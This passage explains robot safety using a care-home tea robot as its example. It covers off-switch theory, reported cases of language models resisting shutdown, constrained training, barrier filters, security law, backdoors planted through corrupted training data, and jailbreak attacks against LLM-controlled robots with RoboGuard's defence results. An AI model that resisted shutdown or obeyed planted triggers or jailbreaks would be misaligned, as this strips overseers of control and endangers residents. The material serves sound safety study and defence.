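Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built on that idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, the robot aims to do what a person would want but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and give the person a chance to switch it off. If U is the value of the action to the person, acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is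 never less than either alternative.

For example, suppose a robot handing a resident her tea is worth +10 if she can hold the cup, which has probability 0.8, and −20 if she cannot. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a carer who always knows whether she can hold the cup has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the carer prevents the bad handovers.

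Now suppose the carer errs with probability e, either stopping a good handover or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This equals the value of acting when e is 1/3. If the carer errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without her. This break-even error rate falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the handover is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless carer | Carer's error rate above which deferring stops paying |
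|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. This uncertainty is hard to maintain because experience normally makes a robot more confident, and the table shows that a robot that is 99% sure should defer only to a carer who is wrong less than 2% of the time.

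That would be acceptable if the confidence were justified. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) argues that it may not be, because a programming error in the robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For instance, a robot might put the chance of a good handover at 99% when it is really 80%. If its carer errs 10% of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to her is worth 8.9, so it acts. In reality acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8, so the robot should have deferred.

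Carey argues that a system's response to a shutdown command should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, not on the whole model of human values being right. The care-home robot's wired emergency stop fits that description, but it protects people only when someone uses it.

Another objection holds even if the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber and colleagues, 2024) gives the robot and the person different information, and shows that the robot's best strategy sometimes includes avoiding shutdown. A carer at the door may tell the robot to let go of a cup without seeing that the resident has already lost her grip. A robot that can see this would serve the resident better by holding on. But a robot whose camera has misread the scene would also decide to hold on, and the carer can't tell from the doorway whether the robot is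 right.

Some of the Berkeley researchers had already asked how far obedience should go. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. This advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong model of what people care about, so Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. The case for obedience is stronger for a stop command than for most orders, because a needless stop usually does little harm.

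### Language models that resist shutdown

These arguments concern idealised agents, but similar behaviour has since appeared in working systems. In 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, and did so less often when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

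The cause may be more ordinary than a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier software-only test by Palisade. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down, so complying meant leaving the task unfinished. The researchers ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, 1,000 times for each wording of the instructions.

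| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless attempts to hand in answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. When it failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. It always complied when the shutdown came after the task was finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting under the same clear instructions.

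Google DeepMind concludes that unclear priorities explain the behaviour better than a wish to survive, although the results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. The model may also have recognised that the test was artificial. In a third of the runs where it received no warning and did not comply, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

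A reader of the post objected that the explanation describes the original worry instead of removing it. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so a model that works this out may resist shutdown unless an instruction outweighs the reasoning, and developers can't write an instruction for every such case. One of the researchers replied that the test gives evidence only of resisting shutdown to finish a particular task, which differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation.

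The reader's point matters more for the care home. A robot that keeps its arm moving to finish a delivery can hurt a resident whether or not it has any general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher's distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy, because clear priorities can correct a conflict between two instructions. If the maker tells the robot to finish the tea round by four o'clock and also to stop when a carer asks, the maker should specify which instruction comes first.

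Wording alone is unreliable protection, however. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own instructions, which it does not claim would work in other settings. A wired emergency stop does not depend on wording, though the home still has to decide who may press it.

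## Safety limits in training and safety filters at run time

Besides fitting an emergency stop, developers can build limits into the robot itself. They can train the policy to keep unsafe behaviour below a set amount, or leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break a stated limit. Both methods can reduce performance, although some robots have finished more tasks with a filter than without one.

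### A budget for unsafe behaviour

The reward in the handover example put time and scalds into one score, so the seconds saved outweighed a rare scald. Constrained reinforcement learning counts the two separately. A program assigns a cost to each unsafe event, and training looks for the policy π that

maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where R(π) is the average task reward per attempt, C(π) is the average safety cost per attempt and b is the budget.

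The usual way to solve this is to train on a single score with an adjustable penalty:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

Here λ is the price of one unit of cost, in points of reward. After each round of practice, the program measures the average cost C and changes the price to

max(0, λ + η(C − b)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 2, a measured cost of 6, a price of 5 and η = 0.5, the new price is 7. The price keeps rising until the robot stays within its budget, and falls again if the robot becomes more cautious than the budget requires. The developer therefore doesn't have to work out the right penalty in advance, as in the handover example, but this works only if scalds occur during practice. If none do, the measured cost is zero and the price never rises.

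A limit on average harm also permits rare severe harm. Suppose a nudge counts as 1 unit of harm and a scald as 1,000, and the limit is an average of 1 unit per delivery. A robot would meet this limit if it nudged someone on every delivery. It would also meet the limit if it scalded a resident once in 1,000 deliveries, the same rate as the quick handover, and touched nobody in the rest. A limit of 0.01 would reduce the scald rate to one in 100,000 deliveries, but the developer would need hundreds of thousands of test deliveries to check that the robot met it.

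### SafeVLA and a 2026 comparison

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to VLAs in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. The homes contained hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects close together, knives near the edge of a table and hot stoves. The researchers set the budget at 20% of the cost that the same kind of robot accumulated after ordinary reinforcement learning.

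| Task | Success, ordinary training | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost, ordinary training | Safety cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Picking up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Finding and fetching an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total safety cost fell by 84%, while success rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Subtracting safety costs directly from the reward worked less well. On the fetching task, that method lowered the cost only to 18.2 and cut success to 45%.

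The reduction covers only the hazards that the robot met in training. When the researchers trained it in simple one-room scenes without the added hazards, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5%. The cost also ignores how bad each violation is, so knocking a knife off a table adds 1, the same as one step of scraping along a wall. The worst attempts improved as well as the average, and the highest cost fell to about a thirty-fifth of its former level. On nearly impossible tasks, the ordinary policy's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. A care-home robot that can't find the right resident should likewise give up without hitting anything. Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, but published videos and no failure rates.

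Tayal and Nambi (2026) partly confirm these results in *ShieldVLA*. They compared SafeVLA with ordinary training in five simulated settings, and SafeVLA violated safety limits less and succeeded more often in all five. But they counted an attempt as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation, and SafeVLA succeeded in just 22% to 59% of attempts.

Their own method uses a second network, which estimates from each camera image and action whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training rewards only progress on the task when the robot can, and only getting back to safety when it probably can't. In a tabletop reaching task, this lowered the cost from SafeVLA's 13.4 to 3.5 and raised violation-free success from 34% to 45%. These figures come only from simulation, and from the developers of a method that competes with SafeVLA. Safety and performance also still conflict.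 When Tayal and Nambi gave the network a simpler signal, which recorded only whether a collision had happened, the cost in the reaching task fell further, to 1.2, but success fell to 25%.

Both methods need the robot to break limits during training so that it can learn the consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves these violations into a learned video model, which predicts what would happen after each action. This avoids endangering real people and objects, but the policy learns about hazards only as accurately as the model predicts them.

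### A filter on every command

A safety filter leaves the policy's parameters alone. The most common design for VLAs uses a *control barrier function*, written h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the robot is within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At each step the filter carries out the command

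u_safe = arg min over u of ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here u_policy is the motion the policy outputs, u is any motion the robot could make instead, and ‖u − u_policy‖² measures how different the two are. The term ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin would change under u, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The filter therefore makes the smallest change that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

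The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero. If the robot starts within the limit and always satisfies the condition, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

Suppose the care-home robot must keep its gripper at least 10 cm from a resident's body, and she reaches out to take the cup. If the gripper is a distance d from her, the margin is h = d − 0.1 metres. When she sits still and the gripper approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at v metres per second, so the condition becomes

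v ≤ α(d − 0.1).

The maximum speed is proportional to the remaining distance. The table uses α = 2 per second.

| Distance from the resident | Remaining margin | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 50 cm | 1.0 m/s |
| 35 cm | 25 cm | 0.5 m/s |
| 20 cm | 10 cm | 0.2 m/s |
| 12 cm | 2 cm | 0.04 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 m/s |

If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second all the way, the filter has no effect until the gripper is 35 cm away. From there, getting to within 1 cm of the limit takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.5. At 100 handovers a day, the filter adds about two minutes a day to the robot's work.

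With a larger α, the arm loses less time but brakes harder. At α = 10, the gripper could keep moving at 0.5 metres per second until it was 15 cm away, but would then have to slow at 5 metres per second squared. That is twice the deceleration at which tea reaches the rim of the cup in the earlier example. At α = 2, the filter slows the arm at no more than 1 metre per second squared, which should keep the tea in the cup even if it sloshes.

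### Switching to a simpler controller

Another design, called the Simplex architecture, replaces the learned policy altogether with a simple controller when the robot nears its limit. The simple controller might, for example, brake the arm in a straight line. A monitor makes the switch while the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller, the monitor, and the sensors and motors they use, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what the policy would have done.

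The switch has to come early enough for the simple controller to stop the arm. If the arm moves at speed v, the switch takes T seconds and the simple controller brakes at a rate a, the monitor must switch when the margin falls to

vT + v²/(2a).

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 17.5 cm to stop. A barrier filter with α = 2 starts acting earlier, at 25 cm, but only slows the arm and lets the delivery continue. After a switch away from the policy, the arm stops. The policy can take over again only once the margin is comfortably larger, because otherwise control could pass back and forth several times a second.

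Engineers can easily calculate a stopping distance for an arm, but it is much harder to calculate the positions from which a humanoid can still recover its balance. A network like Tayal and Nambi's could estimate these positions from experience, but it would be another learned component that engineers cannot verify the way they can verify a calculated stopping distance.

### Measured effects on collisions and task success

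*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to existing VLAs. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the object most likely to get in the way. Depth cameras locate that object, and software encloses it and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids. The margin h is based on the gap between the ellipsoids. The filter's calculation takes less than half a millisecond per step.

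To test it, the researchers added obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in the studies of forgetting. Two later projects adapted this test for moving obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks every object in the scene and treats them all as obstacles except the one the policy is approaching, which it identifies from the policy's internal signals. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects the robot's wrist and forearm as well as its gripper. All three filters worked with the same VLA, π0.5.

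| Filter and test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, fixed obstacles, all tasks | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Hu, fixed obstacles, long tasks only | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Park, moving obstacles, varied objects | 48.5% | 14.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% |
| Park, moving obstacles, varied goals | 90.0% | 30.5% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
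| Park, moving obstacles, varied layouts | 84.5% | 29.0% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Park, moving obstacles, long tasks | 82.0% | 34.0% | 63.5% | 45.5% |
| Agarwal, fixed and moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

Collisions fell in every test, usually by more than half. Success rose in some tests because a collision often ruins the task. Hu and colleagues saw unfiltered robots knock over an obstacle, which then hid the object the robots had to pick up. When Agarwal reran Hu's filter on the fixed obstacles, collisions again fell, from 83.4% to 30.8%, and success rose from 60.0% to 64.9%.

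Hu's and Park's filters both lowered success on long tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can push the arm into positions that the training data seldom covered, such as unusually high above the table, from which the policy may not recover. This is more likely to happen during a long task. The effect resembles the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, except that the filter's correction starts the drift. A filter can also be far too cautious. In one of Tayal and Nambi's navigation tasks, a barrier filter reduced the safety cost from 13.2 to 1.2, but violation-free success fell from 45% to 24%.

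Better design may reduce this loss. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, 2026) applies the limits while the policy is still generating its actions, instead of correcting finished commands one at a time. On Hu's benchmark, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and succeeded in 81.6%. Both rates were higher than those of methods that correct single steps, and the gains were largest on long tasks.

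There is little evidence from real robots. In Agarwal's trial, a small tabletop arm touched a hazard (a bottle or box) in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. People are harder to protect because they move less regularly and change shape as they move.

### Where filters fail

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle, as long as the ellipsoids enclose both. In the tests, the robot still had collisions in 31.1% of attempts. The researchers attribute these mainly to the perception stage, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or underestimated its size. Parts of the arm that the filter didn't protect could also hit things. Agarwal found that in 6 of 624 attempts, a wrong name for the hazard led the filter to guard a different object. A blanket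 over a resident might cause the same kind of error, and the filter would then work correctly but protect the space around her pillow instead of her.

Information can also be correct when recorded but outdated when used, like the cup position in the example from Gao and colleagues. Park and colleagues tested a filter that recorded the obstacle's position only at the start. When the obstacle moved, this filter gave almost no protection in three of the four sets of tasks. In the tasks with varied goals, for example, the robot collided in 90.5% of attempts with this filter and 90.0% without any filter.

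The faster a hazard moves, the more often the filter needs its new position. Agarwal's hazards moved at 5 cm per second, and updating their position once a second gave about as much protection as updating it 20 times a second. A resident's hand reaching for a cup at 50 cm per second covers the same distance in a tenth of a second, so the filter would need at least ten updates a second for similar protection. Park's filter manages 20, but its calculations take 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step on a powerful workstation. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safety check that takes too long can make a correct decision useless.

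Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. Suppose the gripper is 20 cm from the resident, so the margin is 10 cm, and she leans towards it at 0.3 metres per second. With α = 2, the margin may shrink at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the gripper must back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. But if another resident sits behind the arm and the margin there is only 2 cm, the gripper may back away at no more than 0.04 metres per second. Park's filter then stops the robot, while Agarwal's carries out the policy's original command, which removes the protection when the limits are hardest to satisfy. Stopping is better here, though the resident may still lean into a cup of hot tea.

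A handover is also difficult because the resident is both someone to protect and the robot's target. Park's filter ignores the object that the policy is approaching, because the robot could never pick up a cup that it had to avoid. If the filter were used unchanged for a handover, it might stop protecting the resident's hand as the gripper reached for it. Agarwal restricts his filter to objects that the robot should never touch, and says that tasks involving contact need other kinds of limit. For the last few centimetres, the care-home robot would need limits on force and temperature instead of distance.

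Some harms have no such limit. If the robot gives thin tea to a resident who chokes on thin liquids, its distance, speed and force can be the same as in a correct delivery. The margin h stays positive, so the filter passes every command. The home would need a different check, such as scanning the resident's wristband before the gripper lets go, or a policy trained to refuse the delivery.

Filters that take their limits from language could cover more hazards than filters that enforce fixed distances. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), such filters reduced collisions, but they worked less well with camera images than when the researchers supplied the true positions of objects. With images, collisions remained frequent in grabbing and wiping tasks. A filter that correctly interpreted the rule "never give thin liquids to Mrs Jones" would still have to recognise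 Mrs Jones to apply it.

### Learning behind a fixed filter

If the filter stays fixed when the maker updates the policy, its earlier test results still apply, as they do for the laser scanner and brakes. The filter also makes exploration safer, because it can block a bad attempt before it hurts someone. For example, the policy could practise different grips and routes while the filter kept the gripper at least 10 cm from a resident's body.

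Agarwal's experiments involved no learning, but they give a small indication of how changing a policy can affect its performance with a filter. He shortened the policy's calculations to make it faster, which slightly changed its commands. With the filter on and a hazard moving across the scene, the collision rate rose only from 22.4% to 22.9%, but the success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points. Without the filter, the same change had no significant effect on success. An updated policy can therefore collide about as often as before but succeed less often with the filter on, so the maker has to test the two together.

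Practice can also make the policy depend on the filter. If the filter always slows the arm in time, the robot loses no reward by commanding full speed near a resident, and a reward for speed may encourage it to do so. Suppose the policy gives 10 hazardous commands a day and the filter misses 1% of them, or one every ten days. If practice raises the number of hazardous commands to 1,000 a day, the filter will miss ten a day, 100 times as many as before, even though its error rate is the same. A developer can discourage this by subtracting points whenever the filter corrects a command, and can track the number of corrections from one version to the next.

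When the filter changes a command, the corrected motion produces the result. If the log stores the policy's original command instead, training may reinforce a reckless command because the delivery was safe. Recording the corrected motion avoids this and also gives the policy examples of the unfamiliar positions the filter pushes the robot into. Hu and colleagues recommend adding such positions to the training data.

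The filter makes learning safer only for the hazards it measures. Practice may still teach the policy to let go of the cup too early or serve the wrong person, because neither mistake breaks a distance limit. New tasks can also make the old limits unsuitable. A maker who teaches the robot to carry soup, for example, has to adjust the filter's braking for the bowl and test it again.

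## Where security requirements conflict with safety and reliability

A safety filter protects residents only as long as nobody tampers with it. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) points out that a hacked robot can injure people, whereas the damage from a hacked computer usually stays virtual. The researchers found that robots often protected the network their users connect to but not the internal one that links sensors, motors and controller. Anyone with physical access to such a robot might have been able to disrupt it, and in a care home that includes every visitor. The researchers worked for a robot-security company, and newer robots may be better protected. But closing such gaps can make a robot harder to stop or slower to react, and every patch changes tested software.

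### Who may stop the robot, and who may restart it

Anyone near the care-home robot should be able to stop it in an emergency, including a resident who has never used a robot. This conflicts with the security requirement that the robot obey only people it can identify. A stop button that required a staff badge would keep out pranksters, but if the arm were pressing on someone's hand and the badge were in another room, nobody there could use the button.

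The badge reader would add another way for the stop to fail. Suppose a wired stop circuit fails dangerously once in a million hours and staff test it every 730 hours, or about once a month. A fault goes undetected for half a month on average, so the circuit is out of order for about 10⁻⁶ × 730/2, or 0.04% of the time. If the reader rejects one genuine stop in 1,000, the chance that a stop fails rises to about 0.14%.

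Designers usually resolve this conflict by letting anyone stop the robot but requiring authorization to restart it, because a needless start can injure someone who has reached under the arm, while a needless stop only delays the tea. Similarly, under the EU's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. The care home could divide the commands as follows.

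| Command | Who may give it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop this robot, using its button | Anyone | The person in danger may be the only one there |
| Stop every robot over the network | Identified staff | One false command would halt all deliveries |
| Restart | A carer beside the robot | She can see whether the arm is clear |
| Change a speed limit or the safety filter | The maker's technicians | A wrong value removes protection without any visible sign |

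An attacker can halt the service by triggering stops. If a carer needs ten minutes to reach the robot, check it and restart it, six stops an hour are enough to keep it idle. The attacker doesn't always need to press the stop button. David Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, lists false sensor data and denial of service, which disrupts a robot's communications, among the threats to learning robots. A robot that stops whenever it loses its network connection is easy to halt from a distance. If it carries on instead, staff can't stop it remotely during the outage, so it should carry on only if its own sensors and stop button still work.

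If an attack stops the robots that serve drinks in a care home, it does little harm as long as someone else can bring the drinks. But if the home has cut its staff because it relies on the robots, a long stoppage could leave residents thirsty, making the attack a safety problem as well.

### Patching a robot that has passed its tests

Once a security flaw is known, more people can exploit it every day, so there is pressure to patch it at once. But an update can weaken the safety evidence gathered from earlier versions, which is a reason to leave the software as it was tested.

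Some robot makers have been slow to fix security flaws. Alzola Kirschgens and her colleagues cite researchers who found a flaw that could let an attacker misuse arms from Universal Robots. After publishing it, those researchers saw no sign that the company had fixed it. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including the G1 humanoid. It could give an attacker full control of a robot, and one compromised robot could infect others nearby. Makris and Finisterre said Unitree had stopped answering them in July. After the disclosure, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

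A prompt maker still has to decide how long to test a patch. Let a be the daily chance of an attack that the patch would prevent, D the number of days of testing, b the chance that the patch contains a dangerous fault, and f the share of such faults that testing would find. If an attack and a faulty patch would do equal harm, testing first is worthwhile when

bf > aD.

Suppose b is 2%, f is 80% and testing takes 14 days. Testing then removes a 1.6% chance of harm. While few people know of the flaw, a might be 0.05% a day. Waiting then adds only a 0.7% chance of an attack, so the maker should test. If the details become public and a rises to 1% a day, waiting adds about a 13% chance, and the maker should release the patch at once. The home could also disconnect its robots from the network during the tests, if the policy runs on each robot's own computer and the flaw cannot be exploited some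 other way.

The conflict is milder when a patch does not change the policy. For example, a repair to the wireless software does not affect the parameters that determine how the arm moves, so most of the policy's safety record still applies. Testers mainly have to confirm that the repair hasn't delayed any commands or sensor readings.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change what a product does, so that users can get a security fix without accepting new functions. The Act covers products that connect to a device or network, which would include most care-home robots.

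| Requirement | Meaning for the care-home robot |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale | The maker repairs known flaws before delivery |
| Automatic security updates by default where applicable, with ways to postpone them or opt out | Staff can delay an update until the tea round is over |
| Protection of commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes | A visitor cannot raise the arm's speed limit |
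| Protection of essential functions, including against denial of service | The robot can resume work after an attack |
| Security support for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter | Homes still receive patches for an older model |

To account for the conflict with reliability, the Act does not require automatic updates where users would not reasonably expect them, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. A care home might qualify for this exception, but the maker would still have to offer patches without delay. The Act also explicitly requires makers of machinery to meet both its security requirements and the safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation, but it does not specify how long to test an urgent patch.

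After releasing a patch, the maker must disclose information about the flaw, which could help attackers find robots that haven't been updated. The Act lets the maker delay this disclosure, if the delay is justified, until users have had a chance to install the patch.

Makers must already report any flaw that attackers are exploiting and any severe security incident to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market, while the main obligations of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so makers will have to meet its new safety rules almost 11 months before most of the Act's security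 rules. Makers that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

Some robots fall outside the Act. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists medical devices among the exemptions. A robot that only carries tea is unlikely to count as a medical device, but a maker who added a medical function would need to check whether the exemption applied.

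### Security checks and deadlines

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. Both take time, and a robot's motors may need a new command every millisecond.

A motor that receives 1,000 commands a second receives 86.4 million a day. Suppose security checks make one command in 10,000 arrive late. If the arm stops at every late command, it makes 8,640 false stops a day. If it stops only after three late commands in a row, and delays are independent, it makes one false stop about every 32 years. Waiting for the third late command adds two milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 mm. Tolerating one or two late commands therefore removes most of the conflict, but in practice delays tend to come in bursts, so a busy network could still stop the robot.

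Longer delays are more dangerous. If a check relies on a distant server and takes 200 milliseconds, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 cm before the check finishes. Gao and colleagues note that slow planning can coexist with fast corrections of contact if their outputs stay consistent. The care-home robot could therefore check a carer's identity once, when she gives an instruction, and use only a quick authentication check for each motor command.

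Designers can also save time by matching the protection to the data. Camera images of residents need encryption because they are private. Joint commands need protection against forgery far more than they need secrecy. But even a quick check may be too slow for some designs. The collision filter that Park and colleagues tested left only one millisecond spare in each 50-millisecond step, so a two-millisecond check would make its commands late.

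### Training data that someone has corrupted

A robot that learns from its users or from a fleet, such as the 96 robots that practised together, takes in data that other people can corrupt. *Securing the Future* (Afroze, Tu and Hei, 2024) warns that an attacker could teach a robot dangerous behaviour by altering its training data or sensor readings, and leaves open how developers would notice. Li and colleagues, in their survey of the safety of vision-language-action (VLA) models, note that developers often train these models on demonstrations from varied and possibly unvetted sources.

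A robot trained on corrupted data can still do its job just as well. A large network can learn one response for ordinary situations and another for an unusual one, as long as the sensor readings differ between them. Training on ordinary deliveries does little to remove the second response, because those deliveries never trigger it. Researchers call a behaviour planted deliberately in this way a backdoor.

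Let p₀ be the success rate in ordinary situations, p₁ the rate in the unusual one, and τ the share of tests that include the unusual one. The measured success rate is

(1 − τ)p₀ + τp₁.

If no test includes the unusual situation, τ is zero and the measured rate is p₀, however bad p₁ is. Even if the situation arose by chance once in 100,000 movements, a day of 10,000 movements would have only about a 10% chance of including it. With p₀ at 99% and p₁ at zero, the average success rate would fall by about 0.001 percentage points, far too little to notice.

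More testing of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The 3/n rule for clean trials holds only if the trials resemble later use. An attacker can break that condition by making a situation that was rare or absent in the tests common after release. A long clean record is therefore good evidence about accidental faults but weak evidence about planted ones.

Developers can instead use a method Eklund describes, in which a program searches for situations that make a learned controller misbehave, because random tests can easily miss them. This could reveal a planted behaviour if the search covers the situation that triggers it and the program can detect that the result is harmful. A fixed safety filter also helps because it blocks commands that break a distance limit, whether they come from a fault or an attacker.

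The most direct protection is to control who can teach the robot and to record where each example came from, but this can make the robot less reliable. If the maker accepts corrections only from trained staff, the training data covers fewer residents and fewer kinds of mug. Too little variety may already have held back the eight-robot fleet described earlier. Discarding suspicious recordings could also reduce variety, particularly if the checks reject unusual but genuine situations, which are often the ones the robot most needs to practise.

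### A shared policy spreads the fault

Suppose 100 homes have one robot each, and each home has a 0.1% chance per month of producing corrupted data that would change the behaviour of any policy trained on it. If every robot learned only from its own home's data, an average of 0.1 robots a month would acquire the fault. If all 100 robots share one policy, there is about a 9.5% chance each month that at least one home produces corrupted data, and the fault then reaches every robot. The average rises to 9.5 robots a month, 95 times as many.

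The comparison overstates the risk if good data from the other homes outweigh the bad. This dilution works best for situations that every robot meets, and poorly for those that appear only in the corrupted recordings, because the other homes have no examples that contradict those recordings.

Sharing a policy also makes the robots fail together. If one robot breaks down, another can take over its round, but if the fault is in the policy, the spare has it too. Running two separately trained policies would limit the damage, but each would collect 36,500 hours of experience a month instead of 73,000, so the maker would need twice as long to show that either was safe. The two policies would also have to learn from different data, or a single corrupted recording could affect both.

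Restoring an earlier version is quicker than retraining, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to let users reset a product to its original state. A reset could remove a behaviour the robot learned after delivery, but might also bring back a security flaw the maker has since fixed. The maker can avoid this by storing the policy separately from the rest of the software, so that staff can restore an old policy without losing the latest patches.

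### RoboGuard

If a robot takes instructions in ordinary language, an attacker may be able to misuse it without touching its training data. A *jailbreak* is a message worded to make a language model do something its safety training should prevent. Training the model to refuse more requests might block some jailbreaks, but it could also make the robot refuse ordinary requests. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence called RoboGuard, which checks the model's plans without changing the model.

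RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a separate language model receives general safety rules, a description of the robot and a current map of nearby places, objects and people. It never receives the user's message, so the user cannot talk it out of its rules. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the map and writes the result as a logical formula, such as "never go to region 3". The formulas φ⁽¹⁾ to φ⁽ⁿ⁾ then combine into one requirement,

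φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾,

where ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them.

In the second stage, a conventional program checks the robot's plan against φ_safe. If the plan satisfies the requirement, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the program substitutes one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, but not that the language model wrote the right requirement.

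The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They used harmful requests covering seven behaviours, including hitting a person and blocking an emergency exit. They worded each request in ten ways and tried every wording in three kinds of simulated surroundings, making 210 tests per attack.

| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
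|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak from an automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack adapted to RoboGuard's responses | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Adapted attack that also sees the robot's map | Not tested | 2.9% |
| Adapted attack that also sees RoboGuard's formulas | Not tested | 3.8% |
| Adapted attack that sees both | Not tested | 5.2% |

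The robot completed all its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, so RoboGuard caused no measured loss of reliability. On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. But with only 35 harmful requests and ten safe tasks, these results are compatible with up to about 8% of attacks succeeding despite RoboGuard, and with RoboGuard wrongly blocking up to 26% of safe tasks.

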